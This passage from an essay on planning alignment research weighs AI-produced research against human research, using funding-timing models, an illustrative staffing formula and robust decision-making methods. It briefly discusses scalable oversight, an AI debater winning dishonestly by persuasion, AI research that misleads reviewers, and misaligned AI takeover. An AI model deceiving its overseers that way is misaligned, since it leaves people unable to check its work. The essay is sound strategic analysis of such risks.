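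*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) trains agents on a task with a firmer standard, in which they try to reproduce a published paper's figure without seeing that figure. An automated judge grades the attempts. To check how well the judge captures human research taste, 20 people who had doctorates or were studying for them supplied 117 rankings. But an agent that can reproduce a known result may not be able to tell which new experiment is worth running.

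Developers can also train an agent on easy problems, measure how it does on harder ones that people can still check, and extrapolate to problems that people can't check. The extrapolation might fail, and to know whether it had, developers would need either a way to judge the hardest problems, which they lack, or a theory that reliably predicts when skills carry over. Bowkis and colleagues consider developing such a theory an open research problem.

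#### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, often by breaking a hard question into easier ones. In debate, the best-known version, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were more accurate with debate than with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

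Debate may help less with alignment research than it has in experiments. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the positive results come from experiments in which the judge could not see the source material. A reviewer of alignment research can usually read the paper and the data, so the difficulty is knowing what they show. A dishonest debater can also win by being more persuasive.

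The theory of debate has improved. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a method with guarantees that hold even in the worst case, but only for sufficiently stable problems, which are roughly those where small errors in judging the parts do not change the answer to the whole. A safety assessment might not be stable enough. In the ten-test example, raising the chance of a shared mistake from zero to 5% pushed the risk above the company's limit.

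Bowkis and colleagues identify two other gaps in existing methods for breaking up a question. The methods rely on one person being able to answer each smaller question correctly, but some of these questions will still be fuzzy, such as how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model apply to the next agent. The methods also lack a way to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated. Breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Carlsmith similarly suspects that a crowd of untrained workers could not evaluate new string theory however the task was divided.

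### What each view favours

A planner who agrees with Bowkis and colleagues should fund better checking before funding much more AI-produced research. One of their proposals is for an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Another agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much of the original research the studies had captured. People could check a few studies more carefully than hundreds, and would have fewer correlations to account for. The planner should also keep people in charge of choosing measures and writing safety assessments, and fund human research on when skills generalise.

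A planner who agrees with Carlsmith should spend more, and sooner, on compute access and on agents that run alignment experiments. Many of those experiments would be on oversight, so that the results make later conceptual research easier to check.

The imaginary foundation can start with work that both planners would support. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, an idea similar to Carlsmith's string theory experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has asked for a benchmark of research advice on which models do not improve just by becoming more capable in general.

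The results could also move a planner from one view to the other. If non-specialists with AI help repeatedly reached the experts' conclusions on finished research that the AI had not seen, including conclusions about how far several pieces of evidence depended on each other, that would be a good reason to move money towards automated research. Success only on problems with clear answers would be a much weaker reason, since Bowkis and colleagues already expect AI to do well on those. If experienced researchers often approved flawed AI work in blind tests like those *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes, the foundation should move money towards checking and human research.

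Until it has such results, the foundation can add two illustrative ranges to its stress test. One is the share of seriously flawed AI results that pass review, from perhaps 2% to 50%. The other is how correlated those review failures are, from fully independent to all happening together. In scenarios where reviewers miss many flaws and the failures are highly correlated, the foundation should allow for the possibility that early AI help is worse than none.

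## Calculating an allocation from stated probabilities

A planner who knew the chance that trustworthy AI help would arrive in time could calculate how to split effort between human research and preparation. The planner would work out how much research each split produces if help arrives in time and if it comes too late, weight the two amounts by their probabilities, and choose the split with the highest average. Most published models of this kind are about when to spend money on AI safety rather than how to divide it between human research and preparation, but they show which assumptions such a calculation needs.

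### When to spend money on AI safety

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) examines how fast funders should spend their capital before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Its model has one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over the companies developing AGI, and invests the rest.

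Research and influence are both stocks, which spending builds up and time wears away. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses, and spending in millions of dollars, the stock of research changes like this:

change in research per year = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

With an exponent of 0.3, doubling a year's spending buys only 1.23 times as much research, so a funder gets more from spending steadily than from spending everything at once. Influence has even lower returns and loses half its value in about 2.8 years. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% eventually, which is a reason to wait.

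The chance that AGI goes well depends on both stocks and follows an S-shaped curve. Extra research makes little difference when the world is far from ready or almost ready, and a large difference in between. Cook and Corlouer averaged this chance over the years in which AGI might arrive, then used a computer to search for the best spending schedule. The table shows roughly what percentage of its capital the funder should have spent each year up to 2030.

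| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Funders were then spending at most 3% a year, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that they should probably spend faster. But the right rate depended heavily on the timeline. If safety was hard, the rate fell from 35% to 8% when the median date moved from 2030 to 2040. A funder with more time could let its capital grow until it could afford to reach the steep part of the curve. When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best constant rate was 4 to 6%.

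The answer also depends on what money is worth after AGI. An earlier forum post, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, never recommended spending more than 5% a year, even with a median AGI date ten years away. Its model assumed that leftover money would still be useful after a safe AGI arrived. A previous draft assumed that leftover money would have no value, and recommended spending much faster. Cook has since guessed that capital probably won't be useful after AGI, which favours faster spending.

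#### The fire alarm

Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AGI is a known, short time away. The funder could then spend some of its remaining money before AGI arrived. The calculated chance of success rose by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of that money over six months, and by 56% if it could spend 20% over a year. They also found, unexpectedly, that the alarm made it better to spend faster beforehand.

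This is the closest their model comes to crunch time, but they assumed that money would buy very little research after the alarm because only a few people inside secure laboratories could do anything useful. They suggested that anyone who expected highly capable AI assistants could assume higher returns. Higher returns are the more natural assumption for research with a good score to aim at, given the 2026 experiments in which agents did some alignment research for $22 an hour.

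#### Criticisms and old inputs

The economist Phil Trammell thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who could allocate the whole AI safety budget. Someone who controls only part of it must also consider how other funders and AI companies would respond. That makes it a game theory problem, which quickly becomes too hard to solve as the modeller adds detail. Cook replied that funders who want to avoid the same catastrophe may behave enough like a single actor for the approach to work.

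Trammell also found mistakes that made the numerical results unreliable. One was that the relative value of spending before and after the alarm depended on the unit of money. Research spending had an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so $100 million buys about three times as much research before the alarm as after it if the modeller counts in millions of dollars, but 100 times as much if the modeller counts in single dollars. The table above assumes no alarm and so avoids this mistake, but Cook has not recomputed the fire-alarm results with a corrected method.

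Cook and Corlouer's inputs are now badly out of date. They assumed that funders had $4 billion for AI safety, but more than half the wealth behind that estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed a few weeks later. They took 2040 as a medium timeline, while some forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In their model, shorter timelines favour spending faster but having less money favours saving, so finding the updated spending rate would require running the model again.

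A newer model, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), supports spending early for a different reason. It divides an AI company's compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. A constant increase in safety compute, taken from customers, lowers that chance to 58%. Doing more of the safety research early, with the same total loss to customers, lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects people during all the more dangerous development that follows. The percentages come from assumed risks, but the argument for starting early does not depend on the exact size of those risks.

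### Additive and multiplicative views

None of these models separates research by people from research by AI. A planner dividing effort between human research and preparation also has to make an assumption about how human and AI research combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post from 2025, describes two possibilities.

On the additive view, alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it. If AI will do most of it, what people do now is a small part of the total, and the planner should put more into preparation. On the multiplicative view, people will direct AI researchers much as a professor directs graduate students, and their ability to direct and judge the work will limit what the AI achieves. The post suggests that understanding gained now could be worth ten times as much at crunch time, though it gives no calculation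 for that figure. The multiplicative view therefore favours human research, especially ambitious work that the next model won't make obsolete.

One commenter doubted that people's knowledge of the subject would limit AI research for long. The commenter expected developers' ability to use their strongest models safely to be a more lasting limit, and so recommended work on scalable oversight, which would help every line of research. The post's author replied that nobody can show that better oversight keeps the risk constant, because nobody can measure the risk without more fundamental research. The commenter answered that a safety team could at least judge which of two plans worried it more.

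The multiplicative view therefore doesn't determine the split by itself, because people need more human research if they lack the understanding to direct AI and more preparation if they lack tools for checking its work.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formal model in which each view can be right. AI development consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. Human and AI labour simply add up if:

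share of tasks AI can do ≥ AI labour ÷ (human labour + AI labour)

When AI can do a smaller share of the tasks than its share of the total labour, the tasks that only people can do slow down the rest. For example, if 40 people work with AI equal to 200 people, their labour adds up to 240 only if AI can do at least 83% of the tasks. If it can do only half, Tadepalli's formula gives a total of about 147, using his value for how well one task can make up for another. Doubling the AI labour would raise this to 171, while doubling the number of people would raise it to 237.

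The model describes AI development in general, and alignment research may behave differently. Still, it suggests that people could be the bottleneck now but not later. In the 2026 tests, agents could run experiments but often failed to replace an approach that wasn't working, so open-ended alignment research is probably still closer to the multiplicative case.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a similar argument for the whole economy. They expect the cost of producing work to fall much faster than the cost of checking it, so the amount of useful work will be limited by how much humans can check. They also warn that people learn to check work by doing junior jobs, which AI will take over first. If this is right, a funder who replaces junior researchers with agents saves money now but will have fewer competent supervisors at crunch time. Their argument is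 theoretical, and they don't measure how quickly alignment researchers would lose these skills.

Even if people and AI make each other more productive, money spent on one can't be spent on the other. *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (2026) finds that more reviewers allow a firm to use more AI output safely, but that a firm with a limited budget and unpredictable AI costs has to trade off spending on reviewers against spending on AI.

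### An institute with 40 researchers

This calculation uses an imaginary institute with a fixed staff because it is easier to follow than one for the foundation, which can also move money and compute. The institute chooses a split now and keeps it until the danger date. All the figures are illustrative.

- *N* = 40 is the number of researchers.
- *p* is the share of them who work on preparation. The others do human research.
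- *T* = 4 is the number of years until the danger date.
- *A* = 2 is the number of years until AI help arrives, if it arrives in time.
- *x* = *pNA* is the amount of preparation finished before the help arrives, in researcher-years.
- *m* = 200 is the most useful research that AI could do in a year, in researcher-years, if preparation were unlimited.
- *K* = 40 is the number of researcher-years of preparation needed to get half of that maximum.
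- *q* is the probability that help arrives in time.

If help arrives in time, the institute gets:

useful research = *NT*(1 − *p*) + *m*(*T* − *A*) × *x*/(*x* + *K*)

The first term is the human research done over four years. The second is the AI research done in the two years between the help date and the danger date. The fraction *x*/(*x* + *K*) gives preparation diminishing returns, because the first few problem statements and benchmarks help more than later ones. If help comes too late, only the first term counts.

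With half the staff on preparation, for example, the other 20 people do 80 researcher-years of human research. The preparation amounts to 40 researcher-years, so AI reaches half its maximum output and adds 100 researcher-years in each of two years. The total is 280 researcher-years if AI help arrives in time and 80 if it doesn't.

#### Finding the best share

Weighting the AI research by its probability gives the average the institute should expect:

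expected research = 160(1 − *p*) + *q* × 400 × 80*p*/(80*p* + 40)

Raising *p* slightly loses human research at a rate of 160 and gains AI research at a rate of *q* × 400 × 3,200/(80*p* + 40)². The best share is where the loss and the gain are equal, which means that (80*p* + 40)² = 8,000*q*. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (√(8,000*q*) − 40)/80

When *q* is 0.2 or less, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so nobody should work on preparation. Moving even the first person to preparation would lose more human research than the expected gain in AI research.

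| Probability of timely help (*q*) | Best share on preparation | People on preparation | Research if help is in time | Research if help is too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 0% | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 29% | about 12 | 260 | 114 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 20 | 280 | 80 |
| 1 | 62% | about 25 | 282 | 61 |

The best share ranges from none of the staff to most of them. An adviser who put the chance at 20% would recommend assigning nobody, while one who put it at 80% would recommend half the staff. Averaging their odds gives a share of 29%.

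Researchers rarely state a value for *q*, but their views imply very different ones. Carlsmith's views suggest a high *q*, while Wehner's first world, where alignment research speeds up late, suggests a low one. AGI forecasts don't resolve this disagreement. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, but a late arrival is compatible with either order.

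### What better odds would be worth

An obvious response is to pay for better forecasts. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated their value to a funder using the 2022 model. A funder who went from near certainty in a median date of 2039 to near certainty in 2027 could improve the chance of success by 35 to 40% by changing its spending. For a shift from 2027 to 2039, the improvement was about 20%. When the funder's confidence changed by less than ten percentage points, there was almost no improvement.

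The same pattern holds in the institute's example. If the institute planned for *q* = 0.5 and learned that the true figure was 0.6, changing its split would raise expected research by less than 1%. If it planned for 0.2 and learned that the figure was 0.8, the change would raise expected research by half, from 160 to 240. The opposite correction would raise it by a third, from 120 to 160.

A forecast is therefore worth paying for only if it could change the planner's mind a lot. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world. If he is right, a funder could easily pay for a large forecasting project and end up with nearly the same odds.

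Gan used 13 versions of the model to test what a company loses by fixing its split of compute before it knows how safety research works. In the ten versions where safety research did not also advance capabilities, the fixed split raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points over the best constant split tested. Where safety research did advance capabilities, the increase was as high as 5.9 points in the main case. Some preparation for automated research may also advance capabilities, and the foundation might learn more from studying that effect than from refining its probabilities.

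Gan's first result doesn't show that the institute could safely ignore *q*, because safety research keeps some value in all 13 versions, while preparation in the institute's example is worth nothing if help comes too late.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula also depends on assumptions unrelated to *q*. The table uses illustrative figures again to show how changing one of these assumptions affects the best share of effort to devote to preparation.

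| Change to the example | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 29% | 50% |
| AI could do ten times as much research | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A fifth of AI research does as much harm as sound research does good | 0% | 11% | 27% |
| Others do 40 researcher-years of preparation before help arrives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AI research also depends on human research | 11% | 23% | 27% |
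| Preparation staff switch to human research after two years | 21% | 62% | 91% |

The best share depends on *q* multiplied by *m*, so an error in the amount of AI research matters as much as an error in the odds. The amount is at least as uncertain, because the foundation's stress test varies the share of AI labour that companies might give to alignment from 0.1% to 50%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a model similar to Gan's, and its results likewise depend on how productive safety research is, which it says nobody knows.

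The formula counts all AI research as useful, despite the risk of false confidence that Bowkis and colleagues describe. The third row simply subtracts harmful research, which lowers the effective value of *m* from 200 to 120. That is probably too generous, since one mistaken safety assessment could outweigh a large amount of good research.

The institute's best allocation also depends on what others do. If AI companies and other funders prepare enough, its own preparation adds little, and it should do human research unless *q* is above 0.8. This is Trammell's objection in another form. A small funder needs to find out what others are preparing before it uses a formula that assumes it controls all alignment effort.

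The fifth row uses a simple version of the multiplicative view, in which AI research rises in proportion to the share of staff doing human research and matches the original example when that share is half. The best share of staff to put on preparation then varies much less with the odds that AI help arrives, because human research is valuable either way. If better checking tools were what people lacked, the multiplicative view would favour preparation instead.

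Adding up researcher-years also ignores how much research alignment needs. If 150 researcher-years were enough, the institute could put 6% of its staff on preparation and succeed whether or not help came. If alignment needed 250, human research alone would fail, because it produces at most 160. The institute would then have to put at least 24% of its staff on preparation and hope that help arrived, however low *q* was.

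In the last row, the only change is that the institute no longer has to keep its split for four years. In the original example, people assigned to preparation continue after year 2, when their work can no longer affect the result. If they switch to human research at that point, preparation takes half as much of their time, and at even odds the best share rises from 29% to 62%.

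## Testing allocations against many futures without agreed probabilities

In the institute's example, changing one assumption could move the best share from nobody to everybody. A planner who must settle the assumptions first may never reach a decision. In robust decision making, which RAND developed after its argument about combat simulations, planners instead start with options they might adopt and look for the futures in which each would fail. They argue about how likely those futures are only if the answer would change their choice.

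Planners begin by agreeing on their goals, their options, their uncertainties, and a model that connects the three. They then run every option through the model many times, which Lempert and colleagues describe as producing a database in which each entry shows how one option performs in one plausible future. Next, they use scenario discovery, a statistical search for a short description of the futures in which an option misses its goal. They use that description to redesign the option and test it again, repeating the process until they can accept the weaknesses that remain.

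### A water plan in 200 drier futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to part of Southern California. In 2005 it planned to use 75% more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled water by 2025. The agency was confident the plan would work if the climate stayed the same, but had not checked what would happen if the climate changed.

RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how researchers tested the plan. They built a model of the region's water supply and fed it weather sequences based on 21 climate models. They then ran the plan through 200 futures in which rainfall declined, also varying factors such as urban development, the effect of climate change on imported water and how much rain reached the groundwater. They counted the plan as failing in a future if supplying water and covering shortages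 cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, about 20% more than the agency expected to pay.

It failed in nearly 120 of the 200. Scenario discovery showed that high costs were likely only when three things happened together: rainfall fell sharply, climate change greatly reduced imports, and less water seeped into the local groundwater basin.

The researchers then tested eight revised plans. In one, the agency kept its original plan but tracked its reserve, the difference between the water it could supply and the water people needed. If the five-year average fell below a set level, the agency would capture more storm water and improve efficiency. This reduced the failures from about 120 to about 30. Making every improvement at the start prevented almost all of the failures, but RAND warned that this might use up staff time and political goodwill, neither of which the model included.

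The agency used the results to explain its plan to partner organisations and to argue for some of the more aggressive measures. This is RAND's account of its own work, and it doesn't show that residents got a more reliable supply. The researchers ran only futures with less rain, so the plan's failure in 120 of 200 futures doesn't mean it had a 60% chance of failing.

### Four futures for the institute

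The imaginary institute can go through the same steps on a small scale. Its goal is to get as much useful alignment research as possible before the danger date. It is considering putting 20%, 50% or 80% of its 40 researchers on preparation, and will keep the split it chooses. It doesn't know when AI help will arrive, when the danger date will come or how much of the AI's research will be sound. Its model is the formula for useful research from the previous section. The four futures are illustrative:

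- On-time help: AI help arrives in year 2, and the danger date is in year 4.
- Late help: the danger date is in year 4, and no help arrives before it.
- Half-worthless help: the dates are the same as for on-time help, but half of the AI's research is worthless.
- Slow progress: help arrives in year 4, and the danger date is in year 8.

In the slow future, for example, assigning 20% of the staff to preparation leaves 32 people to do 256 researcher-years of human research over eight years. The other eight finish 32 researcher-years of preparation before the AI becomes available. This lets the AI work at 44% of its maximum for four years, which adds 356 researcher-years, for a total of 612.

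The table shows the total for each split, with its regret in brackets. Regret is how much worse a choice does in a given future than the best available choice for that future.

| Share on preparation | On-time help | Late help | Half-worthless help | Slow progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (8 people) | 242 (38) | 128 (0) | 185 (0) | 612 (82) | 82 |
| 50% (20 people) | 280 (0) | 80 (48) | 180 (5) | 693 (0) | 48 |
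| 80% (32 people) | 278 (2) | 32 (96) | 155 (30) | 674 (20) | 96 |

The regrets come from unrounded totals, so some differ by one from what the rounded totals would give.

The 50% split beats the 80% split in all four futures, so the institute can reject the 80% split however likely each future is, and two advisers who disagree about the odds should both accept this. They still have to choose between the 20% and 50% splits, and neither is better in every future.

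### Rules for choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. One is to choose the option with the best worst case. Another is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. A third is to set a minimum acceptable result and choose the option that meets it in the most futures. A fourth is to give every future equal weight and choose the option with the highest average result. These rules lead to different choices among the institute's splits.

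| Rule | Choice | When the rule is defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | 20% | The worst result would be irreversible, and nobody else is guarding against it |
| Smallest maximum regret | 50% | People with different forecasts must share a plan, and none of them should lose too much if their own forecast is right |
| At least 120 researcher-years | 20%, which succeeds in all four futures, while the others succeed in three | There is good evidence that 120 would be enough |
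| At least 250 researcher-years | 50% or 80%, which succeed in two futures, while 20% succeeds in one | There is good evidence that less than 250 would be useless |
| Highest simple average | 50% | The planner has no reason to think any of the futures likelier than the others |

The worst-case rule is the most cautious. All three splits do worst when help is late, so the rule compares them only in that future. If the institute could put any number of people on preparation, following the rule would mean assigning none. Moving ten people to preparation would lose 40 researcher-years if help were late but gain 320 if progress were slow. An institute might give up that possible gain if it were the only group doing human research, but this would be harder to justify if many others were doing the same work.

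The regret rule balances losses against missed opportunities, but the allocation it selects depends on which options the planner includes. If the institute considers every number of people from 0 to 40, the rule selects 11 people instead of 20. The best result with late help rises from 128 to 160, so the 50% split has a regret of 80 in that future.

The answer also depends on how the institute measures regret. If it measures the loss in each future as a percentage of the best result, the 20% split does best of the original three. That split never loses more than 14%, while the 50% split loses 38% when help is late. Percentages make more sense if an extra researcher-year is worth more when there is little other research.

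Minimums are easy to explain to a board, and they are the right test if alignment would fail with less than a certain amount of research, but nobody knows that amount. The 20% split is the only one of the three that always succeeds with a minimum of 120, but with a minimum of 250 it fails even when help is on time, because it produces only 242.

Analysts have found similar disagreements in other fields. *How robust is a robust policy?* compares five rules for choosing a European energy policy and recommends using more than one, because each emphasises a different aspect of robustness. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) uses cases from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands to study when such rules agree. For the institute, the disagreement is about whether a poor result if help arrives late would be worse than a missed opportunity if progress is slow. Its board can discuss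 that directly, and the answer depends partly on what other funders are doing.

### Finding failures and revising the split

Four futures fit in a table, but a study with thousands of futures needs a computer to find the pattern in the failures. Many analysts use an algorithm called the patient rule induction method. It starts with a box that contains every future and repeatedly cuts off the thin slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the box. It is called "patient" because each slice is small, so one poor cut does little damage.

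Suppose the institute needs 120 researcher-years and wants to know when the 50% split would fall short. It keeps the danger date at year 4 and tests 20 futures, one for each combination of when help arrives (year 1, 2, 3 or 4) and how much of the AI's research is sound (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). Help in year 4 is too late to be useful.

The 50% split fails in nine of the 20 futures (45%). The failure rate rises to 53% when the algorithm removes the futures where help arrives in year 1, and to 70% when it also removes those where help arrives in year 2. Removing the year 3 futures leaves five, and the split fails in all of them. The first description of the failures is therefore that help arrives too late, after year 3.

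The algorithm then sets those five futures aside, searches the other 15, and finds that the split also fails whenever only 10% of the AI's research is sound. Together, the two descriptions cover eight of the nine failures and include no successes. The institute could cover the ninth by extending the second description to cases where 25% of the research is sound, but that would also include two futures in which the split succeeds.

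A description's coverage is the share of all failures that fall within it, and its density is the share of futures within it that are failures. Raising one often lowers the other, and the description also needs to be short enough for people to understand and use. The algorithm produces several descriptions, and the planners choose among them.

Both descriptions show the same weakness. With half its staff on preparation, the institute does only 80 researcher-years of human research, so it misses its minimum if the AI contributes very little. If it put ten people (25%) on preparation instead of 20, the other 30 would do 120 researcher-years on their own, enough to meet the minimum in all 20 futures.

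The ten-person split also does well in the original four futures. It produces 253 researcher-years if the AI's help is on time, 120 if it is late, 187 if half of the AI's work is worthless and 640 if progress is slow. It therefore meets both minimums, which are 250 researcher-years with on-time help and 120 with late help. The 20% split could not meet the first and the 50% split could not meet the second, so the minimums seemed to conflict, but only because the institute had tested so few splits.

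#### Trying to break the revised split

The institute should now look for futures in which the new split fails. In one, the danger date comes in year 3 and AI provides no help, so the split yields only 90 researcher-years. The institute could reach 120 researcher-years in that future only by assigning nobody to preparation. It has to decide whether that future is plausible enough to justify giving up much better results in others.

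In another future, the AI's help arrives on time but misleads people. Suppose the harm is half as large as the benefit of sound research would have been. The ten-person split then scores 53, and the 50% split scores −20, because better preparation lets the AI produce a larger amount of harmful research. Moving people between the two sides would reduce the damage, but the institute would gain more from being able to recognise bad research and stop using it.

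The model could also be wrong. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* points out that robust decision making works best when the parties agree about the outcomes they want and the boundaries of the system. Once analysts have built a model on that basis, changing it can be expensive. This is a serious limitation for alignment, where people disagree even about how human and AI research combine. But analysts can run rival models side by side, as some have done in studies of ageing societies and home-grown terrorism.

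The institute's formula is additive. Under the simple multiplicative version from the previous section, the 20% split beats the 50% split in all four futures, with 311 researcher-years against 280 when help is on time and 825 against 693 when progress is slow. Changing the model therefore settles the choice between these two splits, which the rules left open. The ten-person split does well under both models, with 320 researcher-years when help is on time and 840 when progress is slow under the multiplicative one. It would look worse if people were held back by a lack of tools for checking AI research, because preparation would then be more valuable than either model assumes.

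### Starting from a best estimate

To test robustness with info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, a planner starts with a best estimate of the future and a result that would be good enough. The planner then works out how wrong the estimate could be before each option fell short, and chooses the option that could tolerate the largest error.

Suppose the institute's best estimate is that help will arrive on time and all of the AI's research will be sound. If the institute needs 250 researcher-years, the 50% split succeeds even if up to 15% of the AI's research is worthless, and the 80% split succeeds with up to 11% worthless. The 20% split falls short even if the estimate is right. If the institute needs only 120 researcher-years, the 20% split succeeds even if all of the AI's research is worthless. The 50% split succeeds with up to 80% worthless, and the 80% split with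 up to 64%.

In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend the idea behind this approach, which they call robust satisficing. They argue that people who try to maximise expected value under severe uncertainty may be deceiving themselves. They recommend choosing the option that gives a good enough outcome under the widest set of circumstances.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects to analysis that measures robustness only around an estimate. If uncertainty is deep, the estimate may be far from the truth, and an option that does well near it could do badly in most other futures. The institute's calculation has this problem. It shows that the 50% split can reach 120 researcher-years even if 80% of the AI's research is worthless, but it doesn't consider that help might come too late, in which case the split fails. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*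 (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) cites Sniedovich to explain why it uses only measures that don't need a best estimate.

A planner can aim for a good enough result without starting from a single estimate, so the case for robust satisficing doesn't fully resolve this objection. A better reply is that planners usually have an estimate anyway, and need to know how wrong it can be before their plan fails. Sniedovich's criticism is still a good reason not to rely on a single estimate. Informed forecasts for when AI could do a researcher's job range from 2027 to 2040, so the institute would struggle to defend any one date. Planners could instead repeat the analysis from several very different estimates, which would bring it close to robust decision making.

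### Whether the choice of futures hides probabilities

A Bayesian, who represents uncertainty with probabilities, has a more basic objection. Planners who choose which futures to test must already have some idea of which ones are likely. If so, robust decision making still relies on probabilities but makes them harder to see and criticise. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines whether robust satisficing gets its appeal from such hidden probabilities. It also considers whether planners should settle for a satisfactory result at all, when they could look for the best option while still taking robustness into account.

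The institute's example supports the Bayesian. Averaging the four futures equally gives each a 25% chance and favours the 50% split. Suppose the planner replaces the future in which help arrives late with three versions, in which it arrives in year 5, 6 or 7. All three are after the danger date of year 4, so each split gets the same result in all of them. But late help now makes up half of the six futures, and the 20% split has the higher average, 237 against 232.

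Duplicates like these don't affect the regret rule, which depends only on each split's largest regret. Leaving out a future has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and it can change the result. Without the slow future, the largest regret of the 20% split falls from 82 to 38, and that split becomes the choice under the rule instead of the 50% split.

McPhail and colleagues measured how much such choices matter in one case. They tested 4,611 ways for an imaginary town to control pollution in a lake, using hundreds of sets of futures. Some sets covered the possibilities evenly, and others clustered around four very different futures or ran from the worst conditions to the best. Changing the set often altered an option's robustness score by more than 10%, but usually had little effect on how the options ranked.

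This is somewhat reassuring, because planners mainly need the ranking. However, all the sets came from the same range of values for five uncertainties, so the experiment shows only that planners may have some freedom in how they sample an agreed range. The same paper describes an airport planning study in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one across a narrow range of future demand, and worse across a wide range.

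The best reply to the Bayesian is to use probabilities openly, but only after finding out where they would change the decision. If help can only arrive on time or late, the 50% split beats the 20% split when the chance of on-time help is above 56%. The institute then only has to decide whether it thinks the chance is above or below 56%. That is easier than agreeing on an exact figure, though it won't settle a dispute between advisers whose figures are 20% and 80%.

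The institute can also look for a split that does reasonably well at both figures. The best split at 20% puts nobody on preparation, and the best at 80% puts half the staff on it. At either figure, the ten-person split produces on average only about 13 fewer researcher-years than the best split for that figure. Both advisers could accept it without changing their minds about the odds. A Bayesian would have little reason to object, since the calculation uses each adviser's probabilities in the ordinary way.

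The planner still has to use judgement to choose the futures and the range of probabilities. But a planner who calculates a single best answer also has to choose a model and decide which possibilities to leave out. Listing the futures at least lets others see what is missing and add it.

A further reply depends on what robust decision making is for. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, considers whether to treat such methods as new standards for what makes a decision right. They could instead be procedures that help institutions decide well. On that view, a Bayesian could be right about how an ideal planner would reason, and a real institute could still make better decisions by asking its staff to look for ways its plan could fail. Whether this would help is an empirical question, and the success of such methods in water planning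 is only weak evidence that they would work for AI.

### Futures nobody has listed

A more radical objection is that planners are unaware of many important futures. Adding more runs doesn't help, because the computer only combines uncertainties that people have already thought of. The futures that come to mind are also a biased sample, because they depend on what planners find interesting, whom they talk to and what they have read.

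Critics who take this view argue that adding a category for "everything else" won't solve the problem, since nobody knows how good or bad the futures in it are, or how each option would affect them. Even familiar categories are vague. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers many different futures that people could reasonably value very differently.

The critics apply this to research on AI control. In one of their examples, the research makes a takeover by misaligned AI two percentage points less likely and has a positive effect overall. The effect becomes negative if they give a much lower value to a future that well-meaning humans control. In another example, the research makes a takeover half a percentage point more likely, perhaps because companies become complacent, and also changes the odds of other outcomes, so the overall effect is negative. The critics don't think anyone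 can justify averaging such estimates. They conclude that people who care impartially about everyone, including those in the far future, often have no grounds for preferring one strategy to another.

If they are right, the institute's calculations can't show that the ten-person split is better for the world than the 50% split. Preparation might speed up dangerous AI development in ways the institute hasn't considered. Human research could also have unexpected effects, such as making a company confident enough to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

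In the critics' first example, the research makes a future under well-meaning humans only one percentage point more likely. Its overall effect is therefore negative unless that future is about twice as good as the one under misaligned AI. Many people would say it is far more than twice as good. The second example is harder to dismiss, because safety research could plausibly backfire by making people complacent.

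The best reply is to claim less for the stress test. The institute can still ask which split is more likely to produce sound alignment research before the danger date. The critics accept that unawareness causes much less trouble for narrower goals like this than for judging the total effect on the future. The institute needs separate reasons to believe the goal is worth pursuing, because the stress test can't show that it is.

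Unawareness is also a reason to prefer options the institute can correct later. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, assumes that experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised, and recommends using several models and continuing to learn. To keep learning, the institute could every few months ask people who dislike its plan to propose futures in which it would fail. If outsiders keep finding serious failures that the staff missed, the institute should trust its list of futures less and leave more of its staff and money uncommitted.

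## Ordering actions into a plan that can change course

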